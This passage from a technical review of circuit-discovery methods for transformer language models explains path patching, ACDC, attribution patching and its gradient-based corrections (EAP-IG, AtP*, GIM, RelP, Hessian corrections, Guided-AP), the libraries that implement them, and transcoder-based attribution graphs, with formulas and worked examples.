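By default, it drops any pair whose questions differ in length. The user can instead have it pad the corrupted question with neutral tokens or turn the length check off. Dropping pairs is the safest option, though it may skew the data. In the capitals example, it would tend to remove countries whose names take several tokens.

If the user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can generate corrupted ones, for instance by swapping a person or place for another of the same type. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence. These last two changes leave the answer the same, so they are useful for testing a finished circuit but not for finding one.

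A separate command checks a dataset before the user spends any computing time on the search:

```
circuitkit data check glue --hf-subset sst2 \
    --model gpt2 --max-records 128
```

It runs eight basic checks, including whether token counts match, whether each answer is a single token, whether the model already does the task well enough, and whether the two prompts produce different enough logits. The result is green, yellow (the search may be noisy) or red (unsuitable), with suggested fixes for each problem. Checking that the model can do the task is easy to forget and especially valuable, since there is little point in looking for a circuit that the model doesn't have. Someone still has to read the prompt pairs, because the checks don't test whether the corruption isolates the property the researcher cares about.

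### Path patching

Patching a head does not show which later component used its output. If head A affects the model's output, it might do so only through head B, or it might write to the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases.

Path patching can, because it intervenes on an edge instead of a node. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the IOI study. To test the connection from a sender to a receiver, they proceed as follows:

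1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value, holding all other heads at their clean values. Save what the receiver computes from this altered input.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, inserting the receiver's saved value and letting everything after it compute normally. Record the logit difference.

The other heads are frozen in step 2, so the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues recompute, so "direct" here means that the path goes through no other attention head.

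They used this method to trace the IOI circuit backwards. With the output as the receiver, they first found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then looked for the heads that affect the name movers. An attention head's query and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries revealed the four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values then revealed the heads that detect the repeated name.

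*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method to any set of paths, so researchers can test a claim about several connections at once.

### ACDC

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver by hand and inspected the results before deciding where to look next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time.

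To remove an edge, ACDC replaces the value that passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt. It measures the damage with the KL divergence, which compares the full model's next-token probabilities with those of the reduced graph:

D = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability from the reduced graph, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree exactly. The user chooses a threshold τ, and the algorithm runs like this:

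1. Start with every edge in the graph, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Go to the next node and take its incoming edges in turn, beginning with those from the latest layers.
3. Remove the edge temporarily and compute D again, averaged over the prompts.
4. If D has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop when every node has had its turn.

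Suppose ACDC's threshold τ is 0.05 and D is currently 0.20. Removing one edge raises D to 0.23, an increase of 0.03, so ACDC removes it. Removing the next edge would raise D to 0.31, an increase of 0.08, so ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small increases in D can add up. ACDC also has no target for the size of the circuit, so users who want a smaller one have to raise τ and run the search again.

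ACDC never reconsiders an edge, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where it did. The OR gate shows how this can happen. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still supplies that information. It then keeps the second, which has become essential. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, saw something similar when they repeated ACDC searches on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The runs selected different edges, but the resulting circuits performed the same function.

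ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already analysed by hand. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts use a starting year that ends in 01, so the continuation no longer has to be above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

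That was impressive in 2023, but ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' own version of the hand-made circuit. For this run, they also replaced the KL divergence with the task's own metric, the difference in probability between right and wrong numbers.

The IOI results were more mixed. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but no negative name movers. At about 0.004, it found the negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. This makes sense, because removing a head that reduces the logit difference looks like an improvement.

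### What exact patching costs

Running the model once for each unit is cheap for heads, but it quickly becomes expensive for anything finer.

For edges, the total depends on how many earlier outputs each component can read. In GPT-2 small, a component in layer l, counting from zero, can read the embedding and the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) of each earlier layer. Each head reads these 1 + 13l sources through three separate inputs. The full count is:

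- 31,320 edges into the heads' queries, keys and values
- 1,014 into the MLP blocks, which can also read the heads in their own layer
- 157 into the output
- 432 linking each head to its own three inputs

This adds up to 32,923, the figure Conmy and colleagues give. It is higher than the rough 10,000 mentioned earlier because it counts the three inputs to each head separately. The same sum for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, gives about 1.6 million. (Llama's heads share keys and values in groups, so a count that merged the shared ones would be lower.)

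The number of features depends on the auxiliary network. The table uses an assumed ratio of eight features per residual stream dimension in every layer. This matches the ratio of features to neurons in the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely.

| Units to test | GPT-2 small | 32 layers of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Edges between components | 32,923 | About 1.6 million |
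| Features | 73,728 | About 1 million |
| Edges between features in different layers | About 2.5 billion | About 530 billion |

These are forward passes for a single prompt pair. At ten passes a second, testing every edge in the larger model would take about 44 hours for one pair and six months for a hundred. Processing several prompts together or skipping features that are inactive in both runs, since patching them changes nothing, would reduce the time. But testing each token position separately would multiply the work by the length of the prompt.

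ACDC has the same scaling problem, because it runs the model once for each edge it considers. Conmy and colleagues' nine-head IOI search took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, using 50 prompts and a simpler graph that didn't split the heads' inputs. Some of their larger searches took several hours, even on GPT-2 small. Gradient methods avoid this problem by estimating all the effects at once.

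### Direct patching in 2026

A thousand heads is still manageable, and some researchers continue to patch them directly. Others save time by grouping token positions. For example, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches all the tokens of a question together, then the whitespace and other filler tokens, and then both groups.

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) tested every attention head in five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The models worked through logic puzzles in writing. At each step they had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. For each kind of decision, the researchers changed a fact or rule in the prompt so that a different token became correct, without changing the prompt's length. They discarded prompt pairs in which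 the clean and corrupted logit differences were less than 0.5 apart, to avoid the near-zero denominators described above.

They patched each head at the changed words, to find heads that read the relevant fact or rule, and at the token just before the decision, to find heads that help make the decision. Then they tested the best heads as a group, on new prompts and in both directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the top 30 of 1,024 heads at the decision point brought back nearly all the logit difference for choosing premises and rules. For deciding whether to add another premise, the share recovered was between 60% and 85% across the models.

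The reading heads usually had much weaker effects, whether the experimenters restored or broke them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same information, so losing a few has little effect. This would be the same backup problem, but involving more of the network.

They also looked for connections between the heads they had found, using a simpler form of path patching that doesn't freeze the other components. A strong link in their diagrams therefore means that one head's effect depends on the other, possibly through several heads or MLP blocks in between.

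## Gradient methods that approximate patching

Gradient methods estimate the effects of patches instead of measuring each one, so they can search tens of thousands of edges in seconds. But the estimates can be badly wrong, and most of the methods below are attempts to correct them.

### Attribution patching

Nanda introduced the basic method in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of work begun at Anthropic. The method treats the model's response to a patch as linear.

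Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one unit's activation a, with the prompt fixed and all later layers free to respond. Replacing a with a′ has the effect M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion estimates M(a′) from the value and slope of M at a:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Subtracting M(a) from both sides gives the attribution patching estimate:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

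The gradient ∇M(a) has one entry for each number in a, and each entry is the rate at which M changes as that number increases. If a patch would change a two-number activation by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the estimated effect on M is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every unit. The gradients come from a backward pass, which developers also use to train models. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the gradient at every activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each unit on its own.

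The method uses the gradient from the clean prompt to estimate the effect of replacing a unit's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and the gradient from the corrupted prompt to estimate the effect of restoring the clean value.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, as edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for the edge from a sender u to a receiver v is

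score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and gᵥ is the gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. A receiver's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so patching this one edge changes that input by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The only approximation is in what happens afterwards.

The formula also shows why EAP needs no separate calculation inside the model for each edge. The difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ depends only on the sender, and gᵥ depends only on the receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 445 receiver inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the output). Once the three passes have produced these 602 vectors, a single matrix multiplication gives every dot product. Of the 69,865 results, 32,491 belong to real edges, in which the sender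 comes before the receiver. (Conmy and colleagues' figure of 32,923 also counts the 432 links between heads and their own inputs.)

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that EAP scored all these edges over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU. Exact patching would take about 90 hours at ten passes a second.

Syed and colleagues build the circuit from the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Ranking by signed score would leave out a negative name mover, which has a large effect in the wrong direction.

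Simple sorting can also produce a circuit that contains a head but none of the edges leading into it. That head receives only corrupted input, so including it has no effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead builds the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output, and a final step removes any that lack a path from the input.

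### Where a straight line fails

A simple function shows how the estimate can fail. Let

M(a) = max(0, a − 1)

so that M is zero until a reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Moving a from 0 to 3 changes M from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But at a = 0 the slope is zero, and the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0. Attribution patching would rank this unit as irrelevant.

The error depends on the direction of the patch. Moving a from 3 back to 0 has a true effect of −2, but the slope at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3. The estimate in the other direction is 0, so the method does not measure a fixed property of the unit.

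EAP estimates every effect as zero when the metric is KL divergence, which ACDC normally uses. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore ran EAP with task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

A circuit can fail because it lacks a single edge. Hanna and colleagues found that, on subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits for GPT-2 small did not reproduce the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 edges. The task depends on the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, and EAP had given that edge too little weight. At 100 and 200 edges, the clean-up step removed every edge EAP had selected.

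### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on explaining neural networks, measures the slope at many points between the two activations and averages the results:

effect = (a′ − a) · average of ∇M over the straight line from a to a′

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the true effect of 2. With enough points, this works for any single activation, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

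Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. They run the model on m blends of the two prompts. A blend of "John" and "Mary" isn't a word, so they mix the embeddings:

blend k = x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m

Here x is the clean prompt's sequence of embeddings and x′ is the corrupted one. The edge score has the same form as EAP's, but uses the average of the m gradients at the receiver's input. Because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, the gradients are no longer all zero under KL divergence.

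Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three were usually enough. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, so the method reduces to EAP. In the example above, where the clean value is a = 0, EAP-IG with five evenly spaced steps measures the slope at a = 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The average slope is 0.6, which gives an estimate of 1.8. Five steps should take about five times as long as EAP. In Zhang and Wang's timing on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds, about three times as long as EAP.

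#### Blending inputs or activations

Blending the prompts' embeddings differs from moving one internal activation in a straight line, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Suppose the activation in the example is a = 3x², where the input x goes from 0 to 1. The activation still goes from 0 to 3, but stays below 1 until x reaches about 0.58. The slope is therefore 1 for only the last 42% of the path, and the estimate is 0.42 × 3, or about 1.3. Moving a itself in a straight line would have given 2.

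EAP-IG changes the model's inputs, which changes every activation, so its scores include interactions between units. Changing one head's activation while keeping the clean prompt fixed measures that head alone, as activation patching does.

The more exact version takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang calculate that running ten steps for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. EAP-IG would take ten passes per prompt, however many heads the model has.

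A compromise by Marks and colleagues interpolates the activations of one sublayer at a time, so it needs more compute for deeper models. Hanna and colleagues found that it produced circuits about as good as those from interpolating the inputs. An even simpler method, which averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts without interpolating, did surprisingly well. EAP-IG clearly beat it on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement.

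#### Better circuits without much better estimates

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, although its estimates weren't much more accurate overall. When Hanna and colleagues compared both sets of scores with exact patching, the two methods' errors were almost the same size, and EAP came closer to the exact ranking of all the edges.

However, most of those edges hardly matter. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 edges, and its scores correlated better with the exact scores on every task (always above 0.8). For finding a circuit, scoring the few dominant edges accurately seems to matter more than a low average error.

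### AtP*, GIM, RelP and EAP-GP

Several later methods change how the gradient travels through the model, or the path along which the software averages it.

#### AtP*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where attribution patching gives an important unit a score near zero. They found two kinds of failure, made two changes to the method, and called the result AtP*.

Among other changes, AtP* handles the softmax differently when it scores queries and keys, so that a saturated attention head can still receive a high attribution score. A head converts its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which saturates, or becomes flat, when one token dominates. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one scores 5 points higher. That token's weight is 0.993, and the slope is only 0.0066 per point. A patch that reverses the lead, a ten-point change, would reduce the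 weight by 0.99, to 0.007, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.07.

The other problem is cancellation. A unit may raise the logit difference directly while lowering it through a later head. If these two contributions almost cancel in the gradient, a small error in either can make an important unit look unimportant. In AtP*, a step called GradDrop leaves some contributions out of the gradient so that they can't cancel others.

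Kramár and colleagues recommend using the method to score every unit with little compute, then running exact patching on the highest-scoring ones. They also provide a way to bound the probability that an important unit was missed, which is useful because missed units are otherwise never retested.

#### GIM

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a different problem with softmax, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends only to two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of either token shifts attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though the head depends on the information the tokens share.

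Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass. It adjusts the temperature of the softmax, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on one token. It also treats layer normalisation as a constant and normalises the gradients. Edin and colleagues tested each change separately and found that all three helped, but they say a deeper theoretical explanation is still missing.

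Zhang and Wang compared these corrections on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, plain attribution patching had an error of 4.4%, against 2.9% for AtP* and 2.6% for GIM. For neurons inside MLP blocks, the error fell only from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP* and 31.4% with GIM, which makes sense because the main corrections concern attention. By their count, neither method needs more computation than plain attribution patching. They wrote their own version of AtP* because it has no official code.

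GIM did much worse on the five most important heads alone. On GPT-2's IOI task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching, and it was significantly worse on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. These results may not count heavily against GIM, because it is meant to credit units whose effects other units conceal, and exact patching of one head at a time gives such units little credit. GIM is a poor choice for predicting the result of a single patch, but it may still be a good way to find a circuit.

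#### RelP

Relevance patching (*RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with relevance, which comes from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. That method starts with the output and divides its value among the units that produced it. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, they receive relevance of 3 and 1. The division continues down to the first layer, and the total stays the same at each layer. RelP multiplies relevance by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, as EAP does with the gradient.

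Like EAP, RelP needs a single backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. RelP's results were closer to those of exact patching, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG often select different circuits for the same task, so RelP's accuracy on IOI shouldn't be the only basis for choosing between them.

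#### EAP-GP

EAP-GP keeps the ordinary gradient but changes the path. Much of a straight line between two prompts may lie in regions where the model's output barely changes, and gradients from there contribute almost nothing to the average. EAP-GP starts from the clean embedding and takes each step along the gradient that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. Seth and colleagues note that this requires roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

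The benefit of EAP-GP varies by task. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that the method's circuits scored 83% on naming a country's capital while keeping 0.8% of the edges, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 44% for EAP. On IOI, the gain over EAP-IG at a similar size was just over one percentage point.

### Second-order corrections

The methods above target particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang began with the error itself, by adding the next term to the Taylor expansion. Writing δ for a′ − a,

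M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. If the patch is small enough, most of the error comes from omitting ½ δᵀHδ.

If M(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 1 = 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction is ½ × 1 × 2 × 1 = 1, which brings the estimate to 3. The corrected estimate is exact because the Taylor series of a quadratic has no terms above second order.

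#### Errors from later layers

Zhang and Wang tried correcting the estimates for the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function, which is easy to calculate. The corrected estimates had errors above 750%, worse than the uncorrected ones, which suggests that the curvature does not come mainly from the patched neuron.

They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A change in one activation passes through later attention patterns, MLP blocks and normalisation steps, and most of the error comes from how these components respond. This is their main argument against AtP* and GIM, which repair particular operations but don't measure the full network's response.

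#### Computing the correction

The full Hessian would be far too large for most activations, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Software can compute this Hessian-vector product (HVP) without building the matrix:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, keeping a record of how the software calculated it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ to get a single number, and run another backward pass to differentiate that number. The result is Hδ.
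3. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

On Pythia-410M, this increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Zhang and Wang explain that one product can cover all the components, which keeps the computation practical for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

That shortcut can misestimate the effect of patching one component, because a joint product also includes interactions between components. Suppose M = ab, and both a and b go from 0 to 1. Patching a alone has no effect because b is still 0, but the joint calculation assigns half of the interaction to a, which gives it a correction of 0.5. An exact correction for isolated patches needs a separate product for each component.

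#### A score for unreliable estimates

The size of the correction also indicates how far to trust the original estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the a² example, R is 0.5, so the missing term is half the size of the estimate. A value near 1 means that adding the missing term could double the estimate or cancel it.

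On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. R separated good estimates from bad ones much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least.

They recommend computing R for every component and correcting only those with high scores. In one test on GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. These savings seem overstated, because the numerator of R is the size of the correction, so computing R already provides everything needed for the one-step correction. R is probably most useful for deciding which components deserve exact patching or the more compute-intensive multi-step correction.

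#### Several small steps

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, because the curvature at the starting point may not hold over the whole distance. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each one. In theory, the maximum error falls as 1/K².

If M(a) = a³, moving a from 1 to 2 changes M by 7. Attribution patching estimates this change as 3, one corrected step gives 6, and two give 6.75. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

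Taking multiple steps also helps in cases where a single step does not. For max(0, a − 1) at a = 0, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps give an estimate of 1.8. The formula for R is undefined here because it divides by zero, but Zhang and Wang treat such cases as unreliable.

#### How much the corrections help

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric M was the log-probability of the correct token. Unlike EAP-IG, the integrated gradients method in this comparison varies one head at a time.

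| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too slow to run |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
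| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | Too slow to run |

On IOI, the five-step correction removes more than four fifths of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are large relative to the region where the Taylor expansion is accurate, and a single correction more than doubles the error. Five steps reduce the error to only about four percentage points below its uncorrected level. Applying the one-step correction to a new model without checking some estimates against exact patching would therefore be risky.

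The results on factual recall are weak for every method. Integrated gradients should recover each head's exact effect with enough steps, so curvature alone can't easily explain its 41% error on Gemma-2-2B. Ten steps may be far too few, or part of the error may have another source. More steps didn't help Pythia-410M on the IOI task, where the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35.

The way the prompts were corrupted may be part of the problem. For factual recall, Zhang and Wang replaced the third token of the prompt with a random one. When they instead swapped meaningful names, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", the one-step correction reduced the average error across all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. They used a different error measure for this test, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

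The correction can change which heads a researcher keeps. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 is a previous token head in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, though Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head. Exact patching gives it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads would miss it. The corrected estimate of 0.404 is still too low but ranks it 12th. Its R of 1.32 would have flagged it for checking.

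Some units need no correction. For the output of MLP neurons after the activation function, the typical error was only 4% to 6%, and the one-step correction reduced it by 2% to 7%. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2's residual stream, attribution patching scores had a correlation above 0.999 with exact patching. The correction cut the remaining error by more than 80%, but it would hardly have changed the ranking of features.

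### Learning from a few exact measurements

An alternative is to run exact patching on a small sample and use the errors this reveals to correct attribution patching's estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents a version of this called Guided-AP. It relies on the finding that, on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many units.

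For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and sample from each group.
3. Patch the sampled neurons exactly, and find the median difference between their true and estimated effects.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates.
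5. Add the median difference to every estimate not yet checked.

If the sampled estimates are typically 0.002 too low, for example, the method adds 0.002 to all the other estimates. The median is safer than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors.

With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. A sample of 32 or 64 neurons was enough to estimate the shift.

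The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on IOI and subject-verb agreement almost doubled. Both approaches identified nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP improves the estimates for the rest, which may not change the circuit much.

A second version corrects estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts of the same task. If attribution patching consistently underestimates a head's effect, researchers can measure the average error on some prompts and add it to the head's estimated average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the cases where the correction helps, the savings offset the initial computation after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

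The same procedure doesn't always help. It raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B and showed no clear benefit on subject-verb agreement. The measurements came mostly from prompts on which the head already had a large estimate, so the errors they revealed may have been unrepresentative. For someone with a few dozen prompts, it is probably better to skip this version and check the units that matter with exact patching.

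### Packaged implementations

Researchers rarely need to write these calculations themselves. Auto-Circuit, the library behind *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, takes a model and a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and returns a score for every edge. It gives each edge a mask value that blends the clean signal with the corrupted one:

signal = (1 − mask) × z + mask × z′

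The EAP score is the derivative with respect to the mask when the mask is zero. Users then choose how many edges to keep, and the library patches the others to test the circuit. Seth and colleagues say the library is limited to a fixed set of tasks at about the scale of GPT-2.

Auto-Circuit can also average gradients over several mask values. This moves the outputs of all the nodes towards their corrupted values together, whereas EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that Auto-Circuit's approach gave worse circuits than EAP-IG, their own method, on every task except IOI. Papers that use "integrated gradients" from different libraries may therefore be reporting different scores.

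Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG repository is the more direct choice for that method, and it includes several others. The user supplies prompt pairs, a metric and the number of steps. The code scores the edges of the model's graph, and the user then extracts a circuit of a chosen size.

CircuitKIT, whose tools for building prompt pairs appeared in the previous section, covers more methods. It takes a model name and a task, and needs only a few lines:

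```python
from circuitkit import Pipeline

pipe = Pipeline("gpt2", task="ioi")
pipe.discover(algorithm="eap-ig", level="node")
pipe.summary()
```

The result is a `CircuitScores` record, which holds the score of each component or neuron along with the model, task, method and settings. Every method in the library returns this type of record, so a user can switch from EAP-IG to ACDC by changing one word and still evaluate, display or apply the circuit in the same way.

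The library has thirteen search methods, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues have tested six of them (EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP, ACDC, IBCircuit and CD-T) on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The other seven, including RelP, have so far been tested only with GPT-2 on the IOI task. On that task, finding and evaluating a circuit took 66 seconds with EAP, 87 with EAP-IG, 140 with EAP-GP and 55 minutes with ACDC.

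By default, CircuitKIT scores MLP blocks where they connect to the residual stream, so a "neuron" in its results is one of the stream's dimensions. Users who want scores for the MLP's hidden units, which is what most researchers mean by "neurons", need to set `mlp_hook` to `post_act`.

CircuitKIT is built on version 2 of TransformerLens and does not support version 3 yet. The code is public, but Lexsi Labs, the developer, releases it under its own source-available licence (LSAL v1.1) instead of a standard open-source one. The terms are worth reading before building on the tool, especially for companies.

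Two of its methods need only clean prompts, so they are useful when a task has no natural corrupted version. IBCircuit trains a mask over the model's units, with one penalty for poor task performance and another for keeping too many units. It trains for 1,000 rounds by default. CD-T needs no training or gradients. It splits each activation into a part that is relevant to the chosen source and a part that isn't, then carries both through the model to measure how much of the relevant part reaches the answer. It handles position information and some newer MLP designs only approximately. On GPT-2's IOI task, 12 of CD-T's 15 highest-scoring units were MLP blocks, and the other three were heads outside the published circuit. This could be partly because CD-T has no corrupted prompt to cancel out the general processing that any sentence needs.

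## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

Gradient methods have to estimate effects because most of a transformer responds nonlinearly to changes. To avoid this, researchers who build attribution graphs replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to imitate those blocks using sparse features. They also fix the other nonlinear steps at their values from one prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of earlier contributions, which software can compute exactly. These contributions may not be the same in the original model.

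### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

A transcoder has an encoder, which computes the feature activations, and a decoder, which uses them to predict the MLP block's output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector the MLP block reads, z holds one activation for each feature, and ŷ is the predicted output. The function f sets negative values to zero, and training keeps most features inactive on any given token. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that such networks often have at least 32 times as many features as input dimensions.

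Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output when active. Suppose a feature's encoder vector is (1, −1), its bias is −0.5 and its decoder vector is (0, 2). If the block's input is (2, 0.5), the feature's activation is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and it adds (0, 2) to the predicted output.

A sparse autoencoder uses the same two equations but is trained to reconstruct its own input. Its features describe what a vector contains, while those of a transcoder describe how the MLP block turns one vector into another.

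Some evidence suggests that transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input as accurately as autoencoders copy that output. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and autoencoders of identical design at six places in an image generator. With the same number of active features, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output about as well as the autoencoders or slightly better. This may not hold for language models.

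### Circuits from sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues built earlier feature circuits from sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes how they placed an autoencoder at every MLP block, attention block and residual stream layer, estimated each feature's effect on the output with integrated gradients, and kept the features whose estimates exceeded a threshold.

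The edges in these circuits are also estimates. A path from a feature before an MLP block to one after it runs through the block's neurons, which respond nonlinearly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines very many neurons. A gradient can therefore misjudge their combined response, as it did for max(0, a − 1) in the previous section.

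Size is another difficulty, because three autoencoders per layer usually have more parameters than the model itself. Marks and colleagues applied the method to models as large as Gemma 2 2B.

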